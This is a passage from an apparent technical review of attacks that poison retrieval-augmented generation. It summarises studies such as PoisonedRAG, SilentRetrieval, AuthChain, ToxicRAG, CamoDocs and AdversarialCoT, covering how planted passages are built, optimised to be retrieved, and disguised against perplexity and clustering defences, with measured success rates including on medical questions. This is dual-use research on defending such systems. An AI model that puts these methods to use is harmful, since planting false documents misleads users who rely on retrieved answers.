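| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 | 72.9 |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 91.7 | 96.0 |

The number of passages on each side affects whether a model keeps its original answer. With one passage supporting its answer and one opposing it, GPT-4 kept the answer 65.4% of the time, and a second opposing passage reduced this to 50.3%. This gives an attacker a reason to plant several passages that agree with each other. The models also kept their original answer more often when both sides went from one passage to two, although some of the added passages came from Wikipedia and may have been better evidence.

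GPT-4's ratio reached about 80% on questions about the most popular subjects, so false passages should work best on questions about obscure ones. Some of the original answers in this experiment were wrong, however, so a model's tendency to keep its original answer can also stop it from accepting a correction. This tendency may help explain why Park and Lee's models kept most of their right answers when a conflicting passage was added to five ordinary documents.

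The effect of position varied by model. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its original answer 82.8% of the time when the opposing passage came first but only 33.3% when it came last. Google's PaLM 2 also favoured the later passage. ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and GPT-4's rate changed by less than 2 percentage points. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses can't tell which position would help.

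Xie and colleagues also tested passages about unrelated subjects. Given only one such passage, Llama 2 7B based its answer on it 92.4% of the time. ChatGPT did so 18.2% of the time and usually answered that it was uncertain. When the prompt also included an accurate summary of the model's belief and a passage opposing that belief, Llama 2 based 2.6% of its answers on unrelated passages when there was one and 13.1% when there were three.

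### Health questions, mixed evidence and leading questions

All of these models are old, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* tested GPT-5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason before they answer. It used 27 questions about general health treatments and 22 about COVID-19. Its documents included some that human assessors had marked as helpful or harmful and others that Bigdeli and colleagues had generated with language models for another study. A separate model judged whether each reply agreed with the medical consensus.

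The table gives the percentage of replies that did so for neutrally worded questions about general health. The models received one document at a time.

| Document | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 70.4 | 63.0 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7 | 43.4 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Harmful, rewritten by a model | 60.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 57.7 |
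| Helpful, with its facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Generated from harmful examples on the same question | 6.1 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Generated from the question and a wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Reasoning gave almost no protection against the most damaging documents. GPT-5 answered 81.6% of these questions correctly on its own but only 2.6% after reading a document written from scratch to support the wrong answer. It had no other document to check against, but it evidently abandoned answers it could have given from memory. On the COVID-19 questions, GPT-5 answered 31.1% correctly after reading the same kind of document and GPT-4.1 answered 19.2%, perhaps because their developers had trained them to resist well-known misinformation about the pandemic.

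Documents written from scratch did far more harm than edited ones, as they did in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Their coherence may explain this, but so may their relevance, since a document written from the question addresses it directly. Having a model rewrite a harmful document made it less harmful, possibly because the rewriting softened its claims.

Adding a helpful document reversed only part of the loss. When the question's wording favoured the right answer, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus 1.7% of the time after reading one of the documents written from scratch. Agreement rose to 39.1% when a helpful document came before the false one, and to 45.0% when it came after. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the documents had little clear effect here.

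The mix of helpful and harmful extracts mattered more. GPT-4.1 was almost always right when given eight helpful extracts and two harmful ones. When given two helpful extracts and eight harmful ones from documents written from scratch, it was right on 4.35% of the general health questions, even with favourable wording. The published percentages fit a set of 23 questions, so this would be one correct answer. On the COVID-19 questions, it was right about a quarter of the time.

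The user's wording can also make a model more likely to accept a false document. The experimenters asked each question neutrally, in a form that assumed the right answer, and in one that assumed the wrong answer. In one template, the user reported a doctor's claim and asked how the treatment worked. In the other, the user had heard the claim and didn't believe it. Without any document, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 92.5% of general health questions that assumed the right answer, 88.9% of neutral ones and 66.7% of those that assumed the wrong answer. With a harmful document written by people, the figures were 50.9%, 37.7% and 32.6%. The wording affected the DeepSeek model more. With the same documents, it was right on 53.1% of questions that assumed the right answer and 22.9% of those that assumed the wrong one.

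The study reports that this order is consistent across models and datasets, but some of its results are exceptions. With helpful documents about COVID-19, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time when the question assumed the right answer and 95.8% of the time when it assumed the wrong one. Claude 3.5 Haiku also did slightly better with some unfavourable questions. One of the templates mentions a doctor, so the results don't separate the effect of a false assumption from the effect of an authority. When the document was written from scratch, wording made little difference on general health questions, because GPT-4.1 was wrong at least 95% of the time however the user asked.

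## How a false passage gets retrieved

In most experiments so far, researchers put the misleading passage directly into the prompt. An attacker can usually only add it to the collection, where it may compete with millions of other passages to be among the top k retrieved.

### Two conditions

Zou and colleagues require that the retriever place a poisoned passage in the top-k results for the target question (the retrieval condition) and that the generator then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). They test the generation condition with the passage as the only document, because a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

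Text that meets one condition can fail the other. A copy of the question matches it closely but contains no answer, while a convincing false article may share too little with the question to rank high. Zou and colleagues compared these cases by planting five passages for each question in a system that read the top five. The table gives the percentage of the top five that was planted, then the attack success rate (ASR), also as a percentage.

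| Planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| False content alone | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| The question and false content | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |

On HotpotQA, false content alone was enough to get a passage retrieved, probably because the questions name several specific things that any text on the subject would repeat. On the other two datasets, adding the question to the passage raised the attack success rate by about 30 points.

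### A part for the retriever and a part for the generator

The PoisonedRAG attack builds each passage P by joining two pieces of text, S and I, end to end (P = S ⊕ I). S gets the passage retrieved, and I supports the false answer.

The attacker first gives GPT-4 the question and the false answer, and GPT-4 writes I, about 30 words of supporting text. The attacker then asks a model the question with I as its only document. If the reply isn't the false answer, GPT-4 writes a new text, for up to 50 attempts. A passage took 1.2 to 2.7 requests on average, depending on the question set.

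In the black-box version, S is simply a copy of the question. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the retriever's question encoder f_Q and text encoder f_T to look for the S that brings the whole passage closest to the question Q:

S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

The search starts from the question and swaps tokens one at a time, which takes about 26 seconds per passage.

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each set and planted five passages for each question. The collections held 2,681,468 texts for Natural Questions, 5,233,329 for HotpotQA and 8,841,823 for MS MARCO. Without an attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of these questions correctly, respectively. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the black-box result before the white-box one.

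| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97 / 97 | 99 / 94 | 91 / 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 89 / 93 |
| GPT-4 | 97 / 99 | 93 / 99 | 92 / 91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 97 / 96 | 98 / 98 | 96 / 92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 95 / 95 | 98 / 97 | 91 / 74 |
| Vicuna 7B | 88 / 96 | 94 / 91 | 89 / 91 |
| Vicuna 13B | 95 / 96 | 97 / 96 | 92 / 93 |
| Vicuna 33B | 91 / 94 | 96 / 95 | 89 / 90 |

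Access to the retriever helped surprisingly little. The white-box passages made up at least as much of the top five results as the black-box ones, but their attack success rate (ASR) was often no higher. Zou and colleagues suspect that the token swaps in the white-box passages slightly damage their meaning, and that the copy of the question in the black-box passages also makes the generator more likely to give the attacker's answer.

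The attack doesn't need a strong writing model either. When Llama 2 7B wrote the false content, with two worked examples in its prompt, the black-box ASR on Natural Questions was still 92%. In the black-box setting, the system retrieved planted passages for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and they changed none of the answers, so an operator who tests a system on ordinary questions would probably not notice them.

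Planting five passages with k set to five strongly favored the attacker, because nearly all the passages the generator received were false and there was seldom a gold passage to compare them with. A later attack, CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question. Confundo, another later attack, trains its own model to write the false text.

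### One passage for many questions

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the question. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked questions they had not seen. They took a set Q of training questions and looked for the passage a with the highest average similarity to all of them:

a = argmax over a′ of (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a′)

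E_q and E_p are the retriever's encoders for questions and passages. An average of dot products equals the dot product with the average, so the attacker is maximizing the passage's dot product with a single vector, the mean of the question vectors.

Suppose three related questions have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96), each of length 1. Their mean points in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The table shows how a passage vector in that direction scores at two different lengths.

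| Question vector | Score of passage (0.8, 0.6), length 1 | Score of passage (1.2, 0.9), length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A genuine passage whose vector has length 1 can score at most 1 on any of these questions. If the best genuine passage for each question scores 0.9, the planted passage with the shorter vector outranks the genuine passages only on the middle question, while the one with the longer vector outranks them on all three. But both planted passages score 0 on a question with the vector (−0.6, 0.8), so the attacker needs another passage for questions like that one. Zhong and colleagues therefore group the training questions with k-means, which puts nearby vectors together, and write one passage per group.

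Vector length also affects retrieval in real systems. The passages written to attack Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, had unusually long vectors. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of every passage vector at 1.75, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. PoisonedRAG's black-box version doesn't depend on length. Its ASR on Natural Questions was 99% when Zou and colleagues scored passages by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

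Because text consists of separate tokens, an attacker can't move a passage's vector freely. Zhong and colleagues started with a random passage from the collection and adapted HotFlip, a method that estimates the effect of swapping a token. The gradient of the similarity with respect to a token's vector is the direction in which a small change would raise the similarity fastest. For each possible replacement t′, the estimate is

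score(t′) = e(t′) · ∇ sim(q, a)

where e(t′) is the replacement's vector and ∇ sim(q, a) is the gradient at the token it would replace. Each step picks a position at random, averages this score over 64 questions, measures the real similarity for the best 100 candidates and keeps the best one. They ran 5,000 steps on passages of 50 tokens.

The next table gives the percentage of unseen Natural Questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

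| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without labelled questions | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, then trained on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several question sets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| ColBERT | 0.1 | 3.0 | 11.5 |

Karpukhin and colleagues developed the retriever DPR. With 500 passages, the attack placed at least one in the top 20 results for at least half of the questions on every retriever in the table except ColBERT, which Zhong and colleagues attacked with at most 50. ColBERT compares many vectors per passage, so changing one token has less effect. Lengthening the passages to 250 tokens raised the success rate with 50 passages to 20.1%.

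These results overstate the danger to a system that passes only five documents to its generator, since a passage ranked twentieth would never reach it. The passages also almost never worked against a different retriever, with success rates below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever. They did transfer to other collections, and fifty passages built from Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance.

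Zhong and colleagues wrote 50 passages to score highly under BM25, but none reached the top 20 for any test question. A short passage can't hold the distinctive words of thousands of questions.

Most of these passages make no claim, so they fail the generation condition. Including a claim makes retrieval harder because the attacker can't use those words to raise the similarity. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy claim at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest, success against Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

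*Glue pizza and eat rocks* (Tan, Zhao, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) presents LIAR, an attack that tries to meet both conditions when the questions are unknown. (The title refers to Google's AI search, which retrieved a joke from Reddit and advised a user to keep cheese on a pizza with glue.) The attacker knows the retriever but has no questions to train on, and so uses documents from another collection in their place. The objective is otherwise the same as Zhong and colleagues' average.

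A LIAR passage has a part for the retriever, a fixed target and a part for the generator. Optimising both parts together failed because changes that helped one aim kept undoing progress on the other. LIAR therefore alternates between the two parts, starting with the retriever's, and keeps one fixed while it optimises the other. The table gives results on Natural Questions in per cent.

| Version | Planted passage retrieved | Attack succeeded |
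|---|---|---|
| Everything optimised together | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Without the part for the retriever | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Without the part for the generator | 91.5 | 0.0 |
| Full LIAR | 87.4 | 76.5 |

The LIAR attack is meant to produce harmful replies and forced mentions of a brand. Its text for the generator works as a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its safety training, so LIAR is closer to a prompt injection than to a false passage. Its success rate fell to 16.7% on GPT-4 and 2.9% on Claude 3 Haiku, neither of which was used in training the attack. These low rates may reflect resistance to jailbreaks, and are little evidence that the same models would reject a plain false claim.

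### Text that reads normally

Passages written by token swaps are strings of unrelated words and word fragments. They are easy to filter by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a language model finds a text of n words:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(word i, given the words before it))

Random words score higher than ordinary prose on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Zhong and colleagues found that scores from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, separated their passages from Wikipedia's almost perfectly.

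An attacker can respond by writing text with low perplexity, but a readability check can still catch it. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) asked GPT-4o to rate the readability of documents from 0 to 5 and rejected any that scored below 2, a threshold that 97% of genuine MS MARCO documents pass. This check caught 81.8% of the documents from BEAST, an earlier method designed to keep perplexity low, while a perplexity filter caught 40.0%.

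Adversarial decoding selects for readable text as it generates a document. A language model proposes ten likely next tokens for each unfinished draft. The attacker scores every extended draft on its readability and its average similarity to a group of questions, keeps the ten best and repeats. To score readability, the attacker asks a model whether the text is readable and compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. The readability filter caught none of the resulting documents, and the perplexity filter caught 13.3%.

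The method needs no gradients, but it must query the retriever's encoder, which Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker can't do. It covers any question on a chosen subject, using three documents for three groups of questions. In the test that made a system express a fixed opinion, the planted text contained an instruction, so this test measures prompt injection as well as retrieval.

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, starts instead from a real passage, the one that ranks first for the target question. The first stage swaps up to three tokens at a time to maximise

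similarity to the question − 0.1 × max(0, PPL − 50)

The penalty applies only above a perplexity of 50, and about 95% of genuine passages stay below that. In the second stage, Llama 2 writes up to five candidate sentences that continue the passage and state the false answer. Automatic checks discard any that drift off topic, read badly or don't imply the false answer.

The first stage prepares the passage for the added sentence. When Qian skipped this stage and added a false sentence directly to the top-ranked passage, the altered passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% for the full attack. Even a sentence on the right subject can change a passage's vector enough to push it out of the top ten.

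Qian also reran older attacks with one planted document per question, on a collection of 361,000 passages. GPT-4 judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 150 documents of each kind. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspicion rating was at least 4 out of 5.

| Document | In the top ten (%) | Judged success (%) | Perplexity | Flagged (%) |
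|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | – | – | 28.4 | 7.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3 | 38.4 | 847.2 | 83.3 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6 | 48.2 | 412.6 | 56.7 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6 | 57.5 | 32.4 | 14.7 |

The annotators flagged about 22 SilentRetrieval documents and 11 genuine ones. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064), but that isn't evidence that readers can't tell the two kinds apart. The annotators also didn't check whether the claims were true, though a Wikipedia editor might.

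Qian's success rates are better for comparing attacks than for estimating how often one would work, because something in the set-up or judging seems to add successes. SilentRetrieval scored 21.3% even when the planted document contained no false claim, and Zhong and colleagues' attack scored 38.4% in Qian's tests but between 1% and 3% in Zou and colleagues' tests. PoisonedRAG's perplexity of 412.6 is also oddly high for a question followed by GPT-4's prose. It fits the white-box version better, although Zou and colleagues found that perplexity was a poor detector of both versions.

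SilentRetrieval transferred well to other retrievers. Documents written against Contriever reached the top ten for 72.8% of questions with DPR, 61.4% with ColBERTv2 and 57.2% with a commercial model from Cohere. A readable passage about the question is likely to score well with any retriever. Zhong and colleagues' passages hardly transferred, probably because they were strings of odd tokens that exploited the quirks of one retriever.

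GARAG, by Cho and colleagues (2024), puts typing errors into existing documents instead of adding false ones. It finds harmful errors by genetic search, which repeatedly keeps the most damaging versions of a document, then combines and alters them. *RevPRAG* (2024), a study of how to detect poisoning, classes GARAG as a low-level perturbation. A few typos can make a generator miss the right answer, but they don't lead it to a particular wrong one, so GARAG is a better model of sloppy text, such as bad scans and hasty posts, than of someone spreading a specific claim.

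### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that retrievers rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning, an effect they called source bias. This would give an attacker who uses a language model some advantage without extra effort. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to perplexity: retrievers built on pretrained language models give higher relevance scores to predictable text, and language models write predictable text.

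*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) disputes that retrievers generally favor machine-written text and that perplexity explains the bias. Training a retriever on MS MARCO consistently shifted its preference towards machine-written text, but training on NQ320K, a set built from Natural Questions, shifted it towards human text. Training on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, had no consistent effect. Perplexity did not predict which passages the retrievers ranked higher, even when the researchers measured it with the retriever itself.

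*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also attributes the preference for machine-written text to training. It argues that passages labelled relevant differ from the others in surface style, so a retriever learns to use style as a shortcut, and machine-written text happens to have more of the style found in the relevant passages.

The bias therefore seems to affect some dense retrievers but not all. Many deployed retrievers could have the bias, since MS MARCO is a very common training set. It probably adds little to an attack like PoisonedRAG, whose passages already contain the question. It should matter more to an attacker who knows the subject but not the question, because the planted article then competes with human-written articles that are about equally relevant.

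### What lowers the success rate

A larger collection contains more genuine passages that can outrank a planted one. As Qian enlarged the collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of planted documents in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the attack's judged success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. Success fell further, perhaps because the generator also received better genuine evidence.

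The size of the collection made almost no difference to PoisonedRAG's success. Its black-box attack success rate on Natural Questions was 95% with the full 2018 Wikipedia and 97% with the smaller collection. Even in a large collection, few genuine passages are as similar to a question as a false passage that contains the question word for word.

Retrieving more documents dilutes the planted ones. When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50 but still planted five passages, the black-box ASR on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, also planted five passages with k at 50 but reported much higher ASRs: 67% on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 64% on MS MARCO. They used GPT-3.5 as the generator where Zou and colleagues used PaLM 2, and other details of the set-up may have differed too. In both studies, the attack still succeeded on many questions when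 false passages made up about a tenth of the documents.

A reranker is a second model that reads the question and each retrieved passage together, then reorders the list. This is slower but more precise than comparing two vectors made separately. Qian tested reranking and hybrid retrieval (dense plus BM25) against SilentRetrieval with a generator that read five documents. The last column is judged success divided by the share of planted documents in the top five, which roughly estimates how often a retrieved document worked. All figures are percentages.

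| Retrieval | Planted document in the top five | Judged success | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense only | 76.8 | 57.5 | 75 |
| Hybrid | 68.1 | 52.3 | 77 |
| Dense with reranker | 62.4 | 46.8 | 75 |
| Hybrid with reranker | 54.7 | 41.5 | 76 |

Once a planted document was in the top five, the attack succeeded about three quarters of the time under every arrangement. Hybrid retrieval and reranking keep some planted documents out, but they don't make the ones that get through less effective. When Qian added the reranker's score and a word-overlap score to the attack's objective, the planted document's share of the top ten under the combined arrangement recovered from 67.3% to 71.6%.

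Hybrid retrieval should help more against passages written for thousands of unknown questions, because those passages did so badly against BM25. It should help least against black-box PoisonedRAG, whose passages contain every word of the question.

Some systems, such as Self-RAG and CRAG, check whether retrieved passages are relevant before using them. This lowered PoisonedRAG's black-box attack success rate on Natural Questions to 77% with Self-RAG and 78% with CRAG. A larger drop was unlikely because the planted passages are highly relevant.

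Real users won't always phrase a question as the attacker expected. Zou and colleagues generated passages for the original wording of each target question, then had GPT-4 reword the question five times. The black-box ASR fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Most of the planted passages still ranked high, because dense retrievers match meaning and not just wording. This also helps attackers who want to avoid copying the question. Bin Munir and colleagues found that a passage with a paraphrase of the question kept nearly the same rank.

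Chunking, the way an operator cuts documents into passages, could also break an attack. If the text that matches the question and the text that states the false answer end up in different chunks, the retriever may return the first without the second. These experiments added ready-made passages to the collection, so they don't show how often that would happen. A PoisonedRAG passage is a question and about 30 words, which would fit in one of Karpukhin and colleagues' 100-word chunks. But an attacker who plants a whole web page can't be sure where it will be cut.

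## Attacks that need one document and attack writers that learn

PoisonedRAG's highest success rates came from planting five passages per question in a system that read five documents, so the planted passages filled the whole context whenever the retriever returned all of them. An attacker who plants only one passage controls at most one of the five documents, and has to get the generator to answer from it rather than from the four genuine ones.

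| Planted documents | Share at k = 5 | Share at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% (four genuine documents) | 10% (nine genuine documents) |
| 5 | 100% (none) | 50% (five genuine documents) |

These shares are based on the number of documents, but a planted document can be longer than the others. A 220-word planted document alongside four 100-word passages makes up 35% of the words. Not every genuine document contains the right answer, so the planted one may have to compete with only one or two that do.

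An attack can fail even when its passage is retrieved. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) limited PoisonedRAG to one passage for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions. A planted passage ranked first for 90% of the questions, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 30% to 46% of them, depending on the generator.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) attributes such failures mainly to agreement among the other documents and to the model's memory. In its example, a planted document replaced "Kosovo" with "Nagorno-Karabakh" in an answer about a declaration of independence. The attack failed because several retrieved documents repeated "Kosovo" and the answer was already in the model's memory.

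A single document is still the more realistic case, because some attackers will get only one chance to add text and several similar documents are easier to spot. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of planted documents affects attacks against TrustRAG, a defence that removes tight clusters of similar documents and documents that contradict the model's memory. The CorruptRAG attack succeeded on 30.0% of HotpotQA questions with one planted document and 8.3% with ten.

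### Authority and recent change

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, starts by listing what the question asks for, the people and things it names, and how they are related. GPT-4 writes a passage that gives the false answer, then checks whether the passage covers the whole list and revises it if not. This took 1.3 rounds on average. The attacker then adds text in which a suitable institution endorses the false answer, with a recent date.

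Across six generators, AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions. It beat PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, by 21.7 to 36.7 percentage points. A passage that connects all the facts a HotpotQA question needs has an advantage over genuine passages that each contain only one of those facts.

The endorsement seems to help, since the passage without it beat the older attacks by only 10.2 to 18.8 points. This is surprising because Wan and colleagues found that scientific references either had no effect on how convincing a paragraph was or made it less convincing. AuthChain's endorsement may work differently because it repeats the false answer and the question's key terms, which also makes the document more relevant. The two studies also used different models and questions.

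ToxicRAG adds a story about why the answer changed. The document gives the accepted answer, describes an invented event that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several institutions. This could lead a generator that has learned the right answer to treat it as out of date. In one published example, about who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the document notes that older cast lists name Greg Wise, then claims that newly found studio contracts show it was Hugh Grant.

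Lu and colleagues tested ToxicRAG and AuthChain on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. ToxicRAG's ASR was 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. AuthChain's was 80% to 83%, 67% to 70% and 53% to 61% on the same datasets. Asking for 25 institutions instead of 5 made little difference to ToxicRAG, so the number of endorsements probably matters less than the story.

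However, the planted document rarely had to outweigh several correct ones. For Natural Questions, the collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, or about 1.2 per question, plus 100 planted documents. As a result, about 2.4 of the five retrieved documents were planted, most of them presumably for other questions. Those would not support any answer to the question being asked, but they took places that genuine passages would have filled in a normal collection.

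The MS MARCO test was harder, with 9,139 genuine passages. The top five results included a planted document for 66% of questions under ToxicRAG and 88% under PoisonedRAG. Dividing ASR by these rates shows roughly how often each attack succeeded once a planted document was retrieved, which was 92% to 95% of the time for ToxicRAG and 39% to 49% for PoisonedRAG. The story seems to make a document more convincing but harder to retrieve.

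ToxicRAG's lead over the other attacks is less certain. It ranged from 0 to 11 points in single runs of 100 questions, and the questions may have differed between attacks. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG scored 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a later test with the same retriever and settings.

### Text that resembles reasoning

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in recognisable patterns. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote planted documents that imitate these patterns. Each document works through supposed evidence, considers further information and arrives at a false answer.

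They compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen reasoning model of the same size, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On 100 MS MARCO questions, their attack succeeded 56% of the time against the ordinary model and 61% against the reasoning model. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 58% to 51%. The success rate of an attack that ordered the model to ignore its other documents fell from 65% to 32%, so the reasoning model resisted such open commands much better.

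Song and colleagues suggest that a model may mistake such a document for its own earlier reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the document gives arguments for its answer, while an ordinary false passage only states it. Testing this would require a document with the same arguments in normal prose. The style also makes retrieval less likely, since the retriever returned these documents for 89% of questions, compared with 99% for PoisonedRAG's.

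All the attacks became less successful as the reasoning models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### False content among harmless text

Each planted document in CamoDocs joins a harmless piece of accurate text on the subject to a piece that supports the false answer, and neither piece copies the question. The attacker also replaces some words in the harmless piece to move the documents' vectors apart, so that they don't form the tight cluster that TrustRAG detects. Unlike the other attacks in this section, CamoDocs plants ten documents for each question.

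The word changes raised the attack's success rate the most. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, false documents alone succeeded against TrustRAG on 8.7% of questions. Mixing in the harmless text raised this to 11.5%, and the word changes raised it to 28.7%.

They also damaged the writing. Even after a step meant to keep the text readable, the documents had an average perplexity of about 401, compared with 33.4 for AuthChain's (both measured with GPT-2). A Wikipedia editor would therefore probably notice the odd words, even though CamoDocs camouflages its documents against certain software.

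Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs against seven defences. A simple filter that removes documents containing nearly the whole question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to between 7% and 12% on every model and question set. CamoDocs still succeeded against this filter on 75% to 78% of HotpotQA questions, about 40% of Natural Questions and 26% to 28% of MS MARCO questions. But averaged over all seven defences, CamoDocs beat PoisonedRAG only on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO it averaged about 25%, compared with 43% to 45% for PoisonedRAG, because its documents don't repeat the question and so are harder to retrieve.

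### Draft, test and revise

An attacker can improve a document by testing and revising it. In both PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG, a test model reads only the draft, and the writer model revises the draft if the test model doesn't give the false answer. Revision added little to ToxicRAG, perhaps because this test is too easy. A draft that persuades a model on its own may still fail when the model also reads documents that contradict it.

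In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested drafts on the target system. If the retriever doesn't return the document, the writer model makes it more relevant. If the generator receives the document but rejects it, the writer model searches the generator's reasoning for the evidence it relied on, then adds a counterargument. The process stops after three rounds.

The table gives the ASR in per cent for 100 questions from each set, with the first draft's result before the revised document's.

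| Generator | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 / 67 | 28 / 66 | 39 / 75 |
| Qwen3 | 40 / 71 | 34 / 74 | 47 / 80 |
| GLM-4.5 | 29 / 59 | 21 / 52 | 39 / 71 |

(The 59% for GLM-4.5 is probably an error, because the published rates for retrieval and persuasion multiply to 52%.)

Most of the gain from revision came from persuasion. For DeepSeek-R1 on MS MARCO, revision raised the retrieval rate from 73% to 90% and the success rate of retrieved documents from 47.9% to 74.4%. Better retrieval alone would have raised the overall attack success rate (ASR) from 35% to about 43%, and better persuasion alone would have raised it to about 54%.

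Song and colleagues also compared AdversarialCoT with PoisonedRAG on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from their 2025 study. AdversarialCoT succeeded 74% of the time and PoisonedRAG 51%, but only AdversarialCoT's documents were revised using feedback. Without revision, AdversarialCoT succeeded 56% of the time, so most of its lead came from the feedback. Revision might have improved PoisonedRAG's results too.

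This attacker needs more access than most. The system has to show its reasoning and the documents it retrieved, and it has to index each new draft before the next round. The study assumes that the attacker can't change or delete existing documents, which fits poorly with replacing one draft with another. Someone who owns a web page could replace drafts there, but would have to wait for the system to index the page again.

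The revised documents were also partly specific to one model. Documents written against Qwen3 lost 31% to 65% of their effectiveness when Song and colleagues tested them on the other two models. Documents written against GLM-4.5, the most resistant of the three, worked better on Qwen3 than on GLM-4.5 itself for two of the three question sets. An attacker who doesn't know the target model might therefore do best by practising on a resistant one.

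### Training the writer

Revision improves one document at a time. An attacker can instead train the writer with reinforcement learning, scoring each attempt and making high-scoring choices more likely. This replaces hand-written rules about what a convincing document looks like. ATM applies the same idea to defence by training a generator against an attacker that learns alongside it.

ReGENT, from Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Silent Saboteur*, learns which words to change in an existing document that the retriever doesn't yet return. It changes one word at a time, choosing from words close in meaning to the original or from the question's keywords. The reward for step t is

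rₜ = λΔRₜ + Gₜ − Pₜ

ΔRₜ is the increase in relevance to the question, and λ sets its weight. Gₜ is a language model's rating of how much the document influenced the answer. Pₜ is a penalty that applies to the document only if its meaning differs too much from the original's. Because the attacker can't see the target's relevance scores, ReGENT first trains a substitute retriever on the documents that the target returns.

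The final documents differed from the originals in 3% to 5% of their words. An original document presumably has to favour the attacker's answer already, since so few changes could hardly create a new claim.

Song and colleagues report nearly 50% success from one altered document among more than 8.8 million. The highest figure, 47%, comes from questions about disputed topics, which used a separate set of about 2,000 documents. On factual questions from MS MARCO, the larger collection, the attack success rate was 45% with Llama 3 8B, 44% with Qwen2.5 7B and 40% with GPT-4o. The system read only three documents, so the altered one made up a third of the context.

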